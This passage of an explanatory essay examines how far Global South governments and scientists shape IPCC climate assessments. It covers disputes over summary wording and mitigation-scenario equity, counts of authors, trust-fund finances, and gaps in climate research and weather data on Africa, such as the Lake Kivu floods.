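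Southern governments again forced the change, this time led by oil exporters. The dispute also divided the scientists, since all six writers in *Science* had helped write the mitigation report. Dubash worked in New Delhi, but his two co-authors worked in Princeton and Stockholm, so nationality can't explain their position. The governments had exposed a hidden value choice in 1995. They had a similar argument in 2014, but readers of the summary ended up with less information. Southern influence can make the text better or worse, and the number of successful objections doesn't show which.

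### Income gaps in the mitigation scenarios

The third dispute concerns the models that researchers use to find ways of limiting warming. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, who work in India, examined 556 scenarios from the sixth assessment in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). They found that in 2050 sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia, with about 60% of the world's people, would still have below-average income per person, and energy use would remain similarly unequal. In their view, the scenarios meet the temperature limits partly by assuming that poor people will continue to consume little.

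Modellers can produce such a result without intending to. They usually start with outside projections of population and economic growth, then have the model find the cheapest worldwide set of emission cuts that meets a temperature limit, often with a single carbon price everywhere. Many of the cheapest cuts are in developing countries, where labour and land cost less and much of the energy system has yet to be built. A single price also discourages energy use most among the poorest people. In some models, each region's welfare is weighted so that the cheapest solution involves no transfers from rich regions to poor ones. These weights take the existing distribution of income as given, much as the valuations of life did in 1995.

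Modellers reply that a least-cost scenario shows where cuts would be cheapest but leaves open who should pay for them. Rich countries could finance cuts in India or Nigeria so that people there don't bear the cost. Modellers add that the growth projections are assumptions about what might happen, not recommendations. The IPCC cautioned in the summary of its sixth assessment's mitigation volume that most global scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and said that it was neutral on the assumptions behind the scenarios.

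The IPCC had already identified the weak point of this reply in 1995, when it stated that analysts may separate efficiency from equity only if institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs. If nobody expects transfers on the necessary scale, a scenario that is fair only with them is a poor guide to what countries could accept. In the same summary, governments acknowledged that most models of this kind represented developing economies badly, for example by leaving out informal work, and that this could bias global results. Indian researchers were thus pressing a criticism that the IPCC had accepted in principle almost thirty years earlier.

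The finding about average income is the weaker half of their case, though. A few very rich regions pull the world average up, so most people can remain below it while the gap narrows. Suppose that income per person in a poor region triples from $5,000 to $15,000 while the world average doubles from $12,000 to $24,000. The region is still below average, but its income has risen from 42% of the average to 63%. Showing that the scenarios preserve today's gaps requires measuring how fast regions converge. The finding on energy is stronger evidence, because energy use depends partly on which emissions cuts the model calculates to be cheapest, whereas modellers mostly enter the income projections at the start.

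Nobody has yet forced a change here comparable to those of 1995 and 2014. The IPCC approved its caveat about equity in April 2022, so a paper published in 2024 can't have caused it, although similar complaints were already common. Adding Indian authors to the chapter on scenarios would have a limited effect, because most of the large modelling teams that submit scenarios work in Europe, the United States and Japan.

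### New chapters in the seventh assessment

Governments have changed what authors must cover in AR7. The outline of the volume on impacts and adaptation includes a chapter on finance and another on responses to losses and damages, the harm that countries fail to avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. In the sixth assessment, that volume covered both subjects partly in cross-chapter boxes. The mitigation volume has had a finance chapter since 2014.

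Both subjects matter a lot to poorer countries. Small island states have asked for help with climate losses since the early 1990s, and most developing countries need outside money to adapt. A dedicated chapter gives a subject a team, a page allowance and several years of attention, and it may encourage researchers to publish on the subject in time to be cited. This could improve coverage of the subject more than adding an author or two to an existing chapter.

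Governments settled these outlines before the IPCC chose its authors, so this is another case of influence through governments, with some help from scientists. The results are unknown because the IPCC has not published the volume. If most studies of losses cover rich countries, the authors will have to extrapolate, as the economists did in 1995, or report that they can't say much.

### Evidence on the effect of authors' origins

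These disputes show that Southern governments can change a summary. The IPCC's efforts to recruit Southern authors would lead one to expect that those authors change chapters too, but the disputes provide almost no evidence of this. That may partly be because public disputes don't reveal cases where an author privately persuades colleagues to drop a bad assumption.

There is little causal evidence that an author's origin affects the findings or citations of an IPCC chapter. Most systematic research counts authors or maps who has published with whom, which describes the teams but doesn't test how they affected the text. Research on the approval sessions has found that governments' preferences about scientific wording tend to follow their climate policy preferences. This fits the events of 2014 well, but it concerns delegates rather than authors.

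Simple comparisons between chapters or successive assessments would mislead about the effect of Southern participation. A chapter on Africa has more African authors than a chapter on ice sheets and cites more research from Africa, but it would cite more of that research whoever wrote it. Across successive assessments, the number of authors from poorer countries grew at the same time as the research on those countries. A better test would follow individual passages from one draft to the next. The IPCC publishes its drafts after each report is finished, along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so researchers could check which objections led to changes and where the objectors worked. This test would still miss whatever the authors settled among themselves before the first draft.

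## Who writes the IPCC reports, and what was done to widen participation

About 100 people wrote the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990. In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) found that 11% of them worked in the Global South. The share rose to 38% for the sixth assessment and 42% for the seventh, or 280 of 664 authors. The 1990 figure is rough because the IPCC's secretariat kept poor author records in the early cycles, but the rise is far too large to be explained by errors in those records.

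The last increase, from 38% to 42%, is harder to interpret because the two analyses divide North and South differently. The 2023 analysis counts all of Asia as South, while the 2025 analysis moves Japan to the North and the Pacific islands to the South. Two Japanese institutions supply ten AR7 authors, so the 42% would probably be nearer 44% under the 2023 classification, and the real increase since the sixth assessment is probably larger than four points.

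Counts that go by citizenship or use the IPCC's own categories come out higher:

| Who counted | What they counted | 1990 | Sixth assessment | AR7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon | Authors who work in the Global South | 11% | 38% | 42% |
| Tandon | Citizens of Global South countries | no data | no full count | 50% |
| IPCC | Authors from developing countries and economies in transition | no data | 44% | 51.4% |

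People from Southern countries who work abroad account for most of the gap between 42% and 51.4%. If half of the 664 authors are citizens of Southern countries, that is about 332 people, 52 more than work there. British institutions employ 59 AR7 authors, more than any other country's, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Some people move the other way, as 13 authors work in Saudi Arabia and only five are Saudi citizens. The remaining percentage point or so, about nine people, probably comes from the economies in transition, which the IPCC groups with the developing countries and Tandon mostly puts in the North.

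The share of IPCC authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 44% to 51%, which the IPCC rightly presented as a gain in diversity. Most of the change came from appointing fewer authors from developed countries. Based on the IPCC's percentages, their number fell from about 404 to 323, while the number from developing countries and economies in transition rose from about 317 to 341. The total fell from 721 to 664.

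### Where the gaps remain

The physical-science volume has had the lowest share of Southern authors in every cycle, including AR7. The mitigation volume often had the highest share in earlier cycles, but in AR7 the volume on impacts and adaptation does. This is roughly what one would expect if equipment matters, since running a global climate model takes a supercomputer and a permanent staff, while a study of how farmers cope with drought needs much less.

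The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), a progress report to the member governments, gives these regional shares for AR7. The numbers of people are calculated from the shares and the total of 664.

| IPCC region | Share of AR7 authors | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 29.1% | 193 |
| Asia | 18.2% | 121 |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 16.0% | 106 |
| Africa | 15.7% | 104 |
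| South-West Pacific | 11.1% | 74 |
| South America | 9.9% | 66 |

Africa does not look especially poorly represented in the IPCC's figures, but Tandon's count by workplace puts it last, with around 70 authors, just below South America with around 80. The IPCC counts fewer people in South America than Tandon does, so the two sources must define the region differently. For Africa, the most likely explanation is again that the IPCC counts authors by citizenship, and that about thirty of its African authors work on other continents.

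Regional totals also hide differences within regions. Australian institutions employ 34 authors, nearly half of the South-West Pacific's total, so the region's 11.1% share is a poor measure of how well the Pacific islands are represented. The University of Cape Town has ten authors, about one in seven of those who work in Africa. South Africa ranks eighteenth over the whole history of the IPCC, the highest of any African country. Asia has the fewest authors relative to population, since about half of the world's people live in the IPCC's Asian region. Neither population nor the number of publications is an obvious standard for a scientific panel, and counting publications favors countries that already fund research.

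The posts people hold also matter, because coordinating lead authors have the most responsibility for a chapter. Tandon breaks the posts down by gender but not by region. Women's share has risen in each of the three posts since 2007, but in most reports since then it has been lower among coordinating lead authors than among lead authors. The IPCC publishes its AR7 authors by chapter and post, so it is easy to check whether the same is true of authors from the Global South.

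### What the IPCC tried

Only a few developing countries attended when the IPCC began work in November 1988, and it soon set up a special committee to bring in more of them. Tandon dates the committee to June 1998, which must be a misprint, probably for June 1989, because the committee reported in 1990. It insisted that the absent countries "were lacking in neither interest nor concern" and blamed their absence on a lack of information, poor communication, too few trained people, institutional difficulties and a lack of money. The committee suggested remedies, but its term ended with the first assessment cycle. More than thirty years later, Tandon's interviewees described much the same obstacles.

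The pairing of co-chairs did last, so a scientist from a developing country always helps to choose each volume's authors and run the work. For AR7 the three from developing countries are Xiaoye Zhang of China, Winston Chow of Singapore and Joy Jacqueline Pereira of Malaysia. Singapore is richer per person than most of Europe, and no African or Latin American co-chairs a working group in this cycle. The rule reserves posts for developing countries as a group, and the governments that elect the co-chairs can fill them from the richer ones.

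The IPCC's trust fund pays for authors from developing countries to attend meetings, while most other authors have to find the money themselves. Prabir Patra, an Indian-born scientist who works in Japan and wrote for the sixth assessment, told Tandon that the IPCC almost always funds Southern participants at least in part. But travel funding doesn't give authors time to write. When an IPCC task group surveyed the panel's experts about obstacles to taking part, 55% named lack of time and 31% named inadequate financial support from their home country.

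Some of the experts whom the IPCC brought to Geneva in September 2025 to discuss gender, diversity and inclusion think the fund's eligibility rules are also out of date. According to excerpts from their draft report, attached to the IPCC's progress report, many countries with access to the fund are now richer than several without it, and current practice may send some of the money to Northern institutions. This could happen, for example, when a Kenyan citizen has a post at a British university. The participants did not agree on everything, and the draft calls for a review of citizenship and residence as criteria but does not choose between them.

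The biggest outside push for reform came in 2010 and was mainly about credibility. After people found errors in the fourth assessment, including a badly wrong date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's many recommendations included formal criteria for choosing authors and more effort to recruit local experts for the regional chapters. The IPCC then revised its procedures.

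Author selection used to be casual. Standring told Tandon that in the early days an author might join after a phone call from a friend, and José Marengo, a Peruvian-born scientist who has worked on eight reports, remembers authors inviting whomever they wanted. The process is more formal now, but Standring still calls it a "black box" that varies by country and working group. Yamina Saheb, the French-Algerian lead author, pointed out that Bureau members had published with some of the people they selected. The IPCC has no nationality quota, though Ko Barrett, an American vice-chair in the sixth cycle, said the Bureau monitored balance. The Geneva draft suggests minimum numbers for underrepresented groups "if deemed necessary" and a check of each author list before invitations go out.

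Access to research papers has improved more recently. Saheb found it "very complicated" to get papers through the UN service that the IPCC offered in the sixth cycle, and she thought access to literature was the biggest barrier for Southern experts. According to the draft report of the October 2025 plenary in Lima (IPCC, 2026), the panel had secured free access for developing-country authors working on its special report on cities. It was still negotiating with several publishers on behalf of the AR7 authors, who were due to start work that December. Free access is a cheap remedy that directly affects what authors can cite, and it is odd that the IPCC took more than three decades to provide it. It doesn't help with research that nobody has carried out, or with research in languages that a chapter's authors can't read.

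Valérie Masson-Delmotte introduced training in how to run a mixed team on her own initiative. She saw tensions in early meetings of her working group in the sixth cycle and hired a company to train the authors. She found the training so useful that she wanted it to be mandatory, at least for the Bureau. The IPCC has since signed a three-year contract with the consultancy EY, which gave an introductory session at the first AR7 authors' meeting in Paris in December 2025 and trained 46 Bureau members and staff in February 2026. No one has yet shown that the training changes how a chapter team works. The IPCC plans to survey participants regularly, which will at least record whether they think it does.

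The pandemic forced authors to do much of the sixth assessment online. Masson-Delmotte said that this let some people who were pregnant or had caring duties take part more, though working from home with children didn't help. Debra Roberts, the South African who co-chaired the volume on impacts, said that strong and often male voices tended to dominate Zoom calls. Online meetings also save money and avoid the need for visas. Their drawbacks fall unevenly, since any meeting time is the middle of the night for someone and a bad connection can cut off a speaker. The Geneva draft recommends that meetings be hybrid by default and that organisers rotate the inconvenient hours among participants.

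### Fifty-seven chapter scientists

Chapter scientists are early-career researchers who help a chapter team with technical work and coordination. Northern authors have sometimes had such help from their own institutions, and IPCC chair Jim Skea said in 2024 that he wanted to expand and formalise these roles for people from developing countries, according to the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. Wellcome, a British health research charity, is now funding 57 chapter scientists over four years. They receive a stipend, equipment, IT resources and travel costs, according to Wellcome's *Early-career scientists join the IPCC AR7 effort*.

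The chapter scientist scheme addresses authors' lack of time more directly than any other measure on the list. A coordinating lead author in a developing country often has a full teaching load and no research assistant. A chapter scientist keeps track of the references and the thousands of review comments, which gives the author more time to work on the chapter's argument. Chapter scientists also learn how an assessment works, and Fred Kucharski, a physicist at one of the two organisations that run the scheme, expects some of them to become lead authors.

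More than 5,000 people applied, and about one in ninety got a place. Governments and observer organisations nominated fewer people, 3,771, for all 664 author posts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because applying for a paid junior post is easier than getting a government to nominate you for an unpaid senior one. But coordinating lead authors who read the applications still found it hard to make a shortlist. If qualified young scientists from developing countries are this easy to find, the shortage of senior ones has more to do with jobs, money and nominations than with interest or talent.

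About 28% of the 57 assistants come from Africa, 49% from Asia, 19% from Latin America and 4% from Oceania, so Africans are better represented among the assistants than among the authors. It is too early to know whether the scheme works. Its obvious weakness is that it relied on a charity's money, and the next cycle will have it only if somebody pays again.

It is hard to say which of these measures produced the rise in Southern authors, because they overlapped and because China, Brazil and India built up large research systems over the same decades. The simplest explanation for the latest increase is that the selectors aimed for equal numbers from developed and developing countries and did extra outreach to widen the pool of nominees. Authors from developing countries made up 51.4% of those selected.

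### Whether a seat gives influence

An author from a poorer country may hold much the same views as the Northern colleagues who trained her. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced where the fifth assessment's mitigation authors had studied and worked, and which of them had published together. Universities in the United States and Britain dominated their training. A small number of authors wrote together regularly, while many others had few such ties. Europeans collaborated a good deal with colleagues from large emerging economies such as Brazil and China, while Americans mostly wrote with one another. Corbera and his colleagues concluded that wider geographical participation may bring less variety of viewpoint than people assume.

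The life stories Tandon collected fit this pattern. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere earned his doctorate in France and came into climate research through French colleagues. Marengo earned his in the United States before moving to Brazil. But we can't infer from either man's training what he argued for in a chapter meeting. Someone with a London doctorate who has spent twenty years in Delhi knows things about Indian households that her old supervisor doesn't, and knowing how the supervisor thinks may help her get them into the text.

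Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the Climate Field*, asked which of the same volume's authors had the standing to define what counts as mitigation. They used the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to have others accept your account of a subject as the proper one. Previous IPCC posts, frequent joint publications and a place at a well-known institution all help give a scientist this power. They found it concentrated in a small and closely connected group, tied mainly to Northern institutions. A position in a network is indirect evidence of this power, since a well-connected author may still lose an argument to an unknown one. Some of the group were probably central because they built the models that the chapters had to assess. That is still a form of concentration, though a different selection committee couldn't do much about it.

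A few scientists from the global South have gained similar standing. Marengo and Roberto Schaeffer, both in Brazil, and Youba Sokona of Mali are among the eight people who have written for the most IPCC reports. Someone with their experience probably contributes as much as several first-time appointees, because newcomers spend much of a cycle learning the procedures.

Lead authors also tend to recruit colleagues they know as contributing authors, who are not included in the author counts. A chapter whose official team is half Southern may therefore rely on a much more Northern group for its text and graphs. For the special report on cities, the IPCC advised authors to correct imbalances when inviting contributing authors, and it plans stronger guidance for AR7. The Geneva draft proposes extending the diversity rules for author selection to contributing authors.

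In 2019, the IPCC's task group on gender reported the results of a survey on how participants experience the IPCC's work. The group sent the survey to 1,520 participants and got 533 replies. Only 65% agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully, and 76% agreed that colleagues were respectful to those who did not speak or write English well. Asked about obstacles, 32% named a lack of confidence to challenge others. Several respondents said colleagues had brushed them or others aside because of poor English, youth, race, gender or a developing-country background.

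About a third of respondents did not endorse the statement. This figure is weak evidence, because nearly two-thirds of those who received the survey didn't answer, and people with a grievance may have been either more or less likely to reply. Only 9% of the replies, about 48 people, came from Africa, so the 65% mostly reflects what people from other continents thought about whether their colleagues could contribute. Those who felt confident speaking may not have noticed that a colleague had given up trying.

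Tandon's interviews help to explain how that happens and describe obstacles that don't show up in a list of authors. Masson-Delmotte said that people raised in the United States or Europe are used to open brainstorming and readily disagree with whoever is leading the discussion. In other cultures, typically in Asia, she said, this seems rude, and people wait to be offered the floor. Saheb joked that her generation learned to speak only when sure of a point, whereas Americans learn to speak all the time. Patra, who has spent twenty years in Japan, finds that people still have more trouble with his Indian accent than with a British or American one.

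Authors can also drop away after appointment. Roberts noticed this in the sixth cycle, which was the longest and busiest so far because of three special reports and the pandemic. Those who dropped away were under the most pressure and had the fewest resources, and they were often from the Global South. They had less financial support than their Northern colleagues and less help with children or elderly relatives. Roberts, who came from local government, said employers there often don't see the value of IPCC work. AR7's 51.4% counts appointments made before drafting began. The published counts record who held a post, which may differ from who did the writing, and the difference is probably larger for Southern authors.

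Caretta and Maharaj (2024), who both wrote for the sixth assessment's volume on impacts, made this argument in a commentary, *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. It is useful as testimony from inside the process, but it doesn't measure how much influence Southern authors lose. Roberts similarly told Tandon that there is "a big difference between achieving better numbers and actually having agency".

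Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The Geneva draft recommends that staff monitor speaking times at meetings and report them if necessary. Speaking time is an imperfect measure of influence, since a quiet author may write the best section of a chapter. But team leaders would want to know if half of their team did only a fifth of the talking. They could then try silent writing periods or written comments, which the draft also suggests.

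### Who pays for participation

The trust fund that pays for travel relies on voluntary contributions from member governments, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*. The fund began 2025 with 17.8 million Swiss francs. By 21 October it had received 2.9 million and spent 4.6 million, according to the IPCC's draft report on the Lima meeting. In March 2026 Inger Andersen, who heads the UN Environment Programme, told governments that spending had exceeded contributions for several years. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, add that the fund will soon run out if this continues.

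How soon the fund runs out depends on how much the panel spends. It has budgeted 12.1 million francs for 2026 and forecasts a budget of 12.5 million for 2027. If it spent all of that and contributions continued at their 2025 pace, the fund would be empty before the end of 2027, just ahead of the expensive final stage of AR7. But the panel has spent well below budget. By late October 2025 it had used less than half of that year's 10.4 million, so the fund may last longer. A shortage would hurt authors from developing countries first, since most of the others don't rely on the fund for travel.

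The United States, long one of the IPCC's largest funders, began to pull back in February 2025. The Trump administration kept its delegation away from the plenary in China and reportedly ordered federal scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to stop work on IPCC assessments. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC. NOAA had eight authors in the sixth assessment, according to Tandon, and has one in the seventh (AR7), who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The total number of authors from American institutions fell from 74 to 55, which is still more than any country except Britain has.

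The American retreat raises the Southern share of authors without adding any Southern authors. It also removes a source of in-kind support. In its October 2025 budget paper, the panel thanks the United States, Germany, Spain and Britain for supporting the centre that distributes its data (IPCC, 2025). Authors in poorer countries have few other places to get such data. For thirty years critics complained that the IPCC relied too heavily on a few rich governments. The departure of one of them shows why that reliance was a risk even for the countries that complained.

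Money also limits who takes part when governments meet. The trust fund pays for one delegate from each developing country and economy in transition, or 120 journeys per plenary, each costing 4,000 francs. Rich countries can send as many people as they like. A lone delegate can't follow two negotiating groups at once, and many countries send nobody. Templeton and Wilkins recorded that only 106 of the 195 member countries sent anyone to the March 2026 plenary.

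In 2024 governments asked what it would cost to fund a second delegate. The IPCC secretariat's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025) put the extra cost for 2026–2029 at 2.88 million francs if the second delegate came only to the sessions that approve reports, and 4.32 million for all sessions. The larger sum is about 1.1 million a year, which is small for governments but more than a third of what they had paid into the fund by late October 2025. Governments discussed the idea again in Addis Ababa in October 2026. According to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, which relays a report by Climate Home News, funding a second delegate could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter. Governments did not adopt the idea, because the meeting ended without agreement on the budget or the timetable for AR7.

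A second delegate would probably influence the wording of the summaries more than a few extra authors would, because governments approve that wording line by line. But sending one would not solve the problem of meetings that overrun. The February 2025 plenary ran more than 30 hours late, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reported that many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had left before the final decisions. Delegates from developing countries had to leave Addis Ababa early for the same reason. A second delegate booked on the same flight home would also miss the end, and the secretariat's estimate of 4,000 francs a journey does not separately cover a longer stay.

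## The missing climate research on poorer countries

Paola Arias, a Colombian climate scientist who helped write the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science, told the news agency AFP that "we can only use and assess the available literature". The same article, *UN climate report comprehensive, but regional gaps persist* (2021), describes how little literature there was on Africa. The IPCC divided the continent into nine sub-regions and found that extreme rainfall had increased in two of them, both in southern Africa. For the other seven, it reported "limited data and/or literature". An all-African chapter team would have had the same few papers to work with.

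### A map of 100,000 studies

Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, measured where research on the effects of climate change is missing. They searched two bibliographic databases and found about 600,000 papers. This was too many to read, so they read 2,373 abstracts and marked those with evidence on impacts that have already happened. They then trained a language model on these abstracts and 351 papers from an earlier IPCC report, and used it to sort the rest. They estimate that about 102,000 papers are relevant, with a range of 64,000 to 164,000.

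A second program picked out the place names in each paper and assigned the paper to cells on a map, each up to about 280 km across. A study of one district counts fully in one cell, while a study of a whole country is divided among many. The team then compared this map with a map of where weather records and climate models together indicate that people have changed the local temperature or rainfall. The last row of the table is 100% minus the team's figures.

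| Share of people who live where... | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence is detectable and there are at least 5 studies per cell | 50% | 88% |
| Human influence is detectable and there are at least 20 studies per cell (part of the row above) | 17% | 81% |
| Human influence is detectable but there are fewer than 5 studies per cell | 23% | 3% |
| Nobody has detected human influence at this scale | 27% | 9% |

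Callaghan and colleagues call the difference between rich and poor countries an "attribution gap". Their figures of 23% and 3% understate the gap because they cover only places where researchers can detect a human influence on the local climate. Detecting that influence takes decades of weather records, which many poor countries lack. In parts of central Africa, researchers have not established a trend and have done little work on impacts.

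Callaghan and colleagues conclude that the cells are empty because researchers have studied these places less, not because climate change has affected them less. Only about 5% of the studies mention a place in Africa, which has about 17% of the world's people. Some of the empty cells are in Siberia and the Sahara, where few people live, but they hardly affect the table because it counts people rather than land.

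The model behind the map used only abstracts and made mistakes, and nobody checked the quality of the studies, so five weak ones count as robust evidence. The model's mistakes could explain the fourfold difference in the second row only if they were much more common for poor countries. According to *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026), Callaghan has since helped to build a regularly updated map of 84,990 papers on climate policy, but that map doesn't update the comparison of impacts.

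### Who pays for research on Africa, and who receives the money

Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues (2021), in *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa*, searched a database of 4.5 million grants that 521 funders made between 1990 and 2020. At most 3.8% of the money for climate research went to African topics. Institutions in Europe and North America received 78% of the money for African topics, and African institutions received 14.5%.

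A keyword search put total funding at $1.26 billion, but the total fell to $620 million after five people read the titles and abstracts and discarded many false hits. The Africa chapter of the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* reports the larger total alongside the 14.5% share that went to African institutions. Multiplying the two gives about $183 million over thirty years, but the actual figure is $89 million, because the percentage comes from the smaller total. Halving the 3.8% share of worldwide funding would also be wrong, because nobody checked the worldwide total by hand, and it must contain false hits too.

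Overland and colleagues credited each grant to the institution that led the project. If a British university passed a third of its grant to a partner in Nairobi, the whole grant counted as British. The 14.5% probably understates what African institutions spent, though it fairly reflects who controlled the budgets. The database also includes only one African funder, South Africa's National Research Foundation, and leaves out research that aid agencies pay for directly. Overland and colleagues think the African funding it leaves out is small, since most governments on the continent spend little on research. Mithika Mwenda, who heads an alliance of African climate campaigners, blames governments' priorities more than a lack of money. He told Climate Home News, in *Why UN climate science reports have Africa-shaped gaps*, that governments waste plenty of money on less relevant things.

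Overland and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.09) between a country's vulnerability to climate change and the funding for climate research on that country. Research on Namibia received $17.6 million, while research on the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than thirty times as many people, received about $7 million. Their data end in 2020, just before Britain, the largest national funder since 2016, cut its budget for research on developing countries.

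### The floods at Lake Kivu

In May 2023, floods and landslides killed at least 595 people around Lake Kivu, 460 in the DRC and 135 in Rwanda. World Weather Attribution, an international group that studies extreme weather soon after it happens, tried to work out whether climate change had made the rain heavier. The group's *Limited data prevent assessment of role of climate change in deadly floods* explains why it couldn't.

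In such a study, researchers first define the event by how much rain fell, over what area and on which days. They then look for a trend in past rainfall and use climate models to compare today's climate with one that people haven't warmed.

The Lake Kivu team got stuck at the start. Six weather stations near the lake had readings for 2 May, four of them daily records, but all six stations were on the Rwandan side. Friederike Otto, who co-founded the group, wrote in an article republished by allAfrica that the DRC's few stations were nowhere near the lake. Floods hit the Congolese side in late April and again on 4 and 5 May, when the Rwandan stations recorded no rain that could explain them. The team also tried five datasets that estimate rainfall across a region, partly from satellites, but they differed on how much rain fell on 2 May and where it was heaviest.

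Researchers did have good measurements of part of the disaster. Fink, Ayabagabo and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Tropical Waves in the May 2023 Extreme Rainfall Event*, report that two automatic stations in Rwanda measured 182 and 177 mm of rain on 2 May, and that a radar in Kigali captured the storm. These measurements are enough to show that the rain there was extraordinary, but determining whether such storms have become more common takes decades of readings.

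The team found no consistent trend in past rainfall either. Depending on the dataset, heavy rain had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The climate models showed no significant change so far, but projected more heavy rain over short periods once the world is 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. The team warned that the models' result was "no indication that there is no trend", because the uncertainty was so large.

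Suppose one dataset implies that warming made the worst storms 30% heavier, another that it made them 20% lighter, and a third that it made no difference. A scientist with no reason to prefer any of them can say only that the effect is between −20% and +30%. That range includes zero, so a newspaper could accurately report that scientists found no significant effect. It also includes an increase large enough to overwhelm a drainage system.

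The same problem affects IPCC reports. weADAPT (2023), a website on climate adaptation, explains that the IPCC gives a finding low confidence when scientists disagree, when there is little evidence, or both. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell which applies, and may think the finding is probably false. The IPCC separated the two on its 2021 maps, using grey for too little data and stripes for disagreement. Its *Regional Fact Sheet Introduction* also cautions that a change may be due to warming even if the text doesn't mention attribution. But a government official who sees bright colours over Europe and grey over central Africa could still conclude that the problem is in Europe rather than Africa, even though the IPCC's *Regional Fact Sheet Africa* reports high confidence that further warming will bring heavier rain almost everywhere in Africa.

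This misreading could cost poor countries money. Otto thinks that without attribution studies, African governments may find it harder to claim from the UN fund for loss and damage. Fraser-Baxter reports in *Climate science urgently needed to prepare for extreme weather in central Africa* that only three of World Weather Attribution's first fifty or so studies were inconclusive, and all three were about Africa.

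A fourth followed in April 2025, after floods killed at least 33 people in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital. Two weather stations in the city showed that rain had become up to 19% more intense since 1960, EcoWatch reported, but the other datasets and the models disagreed, and the team again couldn't determine the role of climate change. World Weather Attribution's *High vulnerability and exposure main driver behind Kinshasa’s deadly floods* added that climate change might still have played an important part. It also found that Kinshasa can expect rain like this about every second year. Because such common rain can cause floods there, the city needs drains and safer housing whatever the attribution study finds.

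### Heatwaves that nobody recorded

African heatwaves have gone unrecorded, and more weather stations alone would not have fixed that. EM-DAT, the largest database of disasters, listed only two African heatwaves since 1900, according to IOL's *Better African heatwave data could save lives, shield economies*. It listed 83 in Europe since 1980, with more than 140,000 deaths, according to *Deadly under the radar heatwaves ravaging Africa* (2020), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post. Anyone who ranked the continents by these entries would wrongly conclude that heat does little harm to Africans.

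Harrington and Otto (2020), in *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves*, drew attention to the discrepancy and blamed it partly on sparse weather observations, along with a lack of expertise and poor governance. Still, Otto told AFP that the problem was a lack of data on impacts rather than a lack of weather data as such. Death certificates seldom list heat as the cause, so researchers usually estimate its toll by comparing deaths on hot days with deaths on normal days. They can't do this where nobody counts deaths by the day. In 1992 parts of southern Africa had more than four months of extreme heat, but the University of Oxford's *The importance of recording heatwaves* notes that EM-DAT has no entry for it. A severe drought struck at the same time. Carbon Brief's *Why Africa’s heatwaves are a forgotten impact of climate change* suggests that such a drought can mask the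 effects of heat, so people may have blamed the drought for all the harm.

When local data are missing, IPCC authors sometimes rely on evidence from elsewhere. Between 2000 and 2010, 14 African countries carried out no national household survey that could be used to measure poverty, and 25 carried out only one. According to the IPCC's Africa chapter, much of what its authors know about impacts comes from global studies that use data largely from outside Africa. They used these studies because they were often the best evidence available, but they warn that such studies may be unable to show whether Africans are more vulnerable than other people. The economists who valued lives in 1995 had similarly extrapolated from rich countries.

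### Research that exists but is hard to use

Some of the gaps on these maps may exist because the search missed studies. Callaghan and colleagues suggest adding evidence in other languages later, but they don't estimate how much they missed. For example, a study of floods in Kinshasa, written in French for a local institute, might not appear in the databases they searched. The DRC could therefore have more research than their map shows, though its rainfall records would still be missing.

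IPCC authors may use "grey literature", such as reports by weather services, aid groups and ministries, if they can justify it. These reports matter most where there are few journal articles. But an author has to find each one and judge its quality without the help of journal referees, which takes time that authors in poorer countries often lack. The rule is the same for every region, but it makes a chapter on central Africa harder to write than one on western Europe.

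Indigenous knowledge is harder still to include, because much of it is oral and the IPCC assesses written work. Usually a researcher has to write it up first, choosing what to ask and what to leave out. The Africa chapter nevertheless gives it a prominent place, concluding with high confidence that Indigenous and local knowledge offers a rich foundation for adapting to climate change at local scales. But such knowledge, like a herder's memory of past droughts, still can't fill gaps in rainfall records.

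### What the remedies added

More weather stations would help, but Otto writes that the number of working stations in Africa has fallen in recent decades for lack of maintenance, and that only one in five met the World Meteorological Organization's reporting standards in 2019. Africa has 37 weather radars, while the United States and the European Union, with slightly fewer people, together have 636. A new station can help with flood warnings within a year, which is reason enough to build it, but it won't show a climate trend for decades. Digitising old paper records would help assessments sooner. Fraser-Baxter reports that Rwanda and the DRC have such records, and that fighting has destroyed some of their stations.

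Better regional models have added more to the reports so far. CORDEX, an international programme, feeds the results of global climate models into finer models of individual regions, including Africa. The IPCC included CORDEX projections in the online atlas for its sixth assessment. But errors in a global model carry over into the regional model, and scientists need rain gauges to check the results. Joyce Kimutai, who worked on the Lake Kivu study, told Fraser-Baxter that models still simulate heavy rain poorly in most of Africa, especially the centre.

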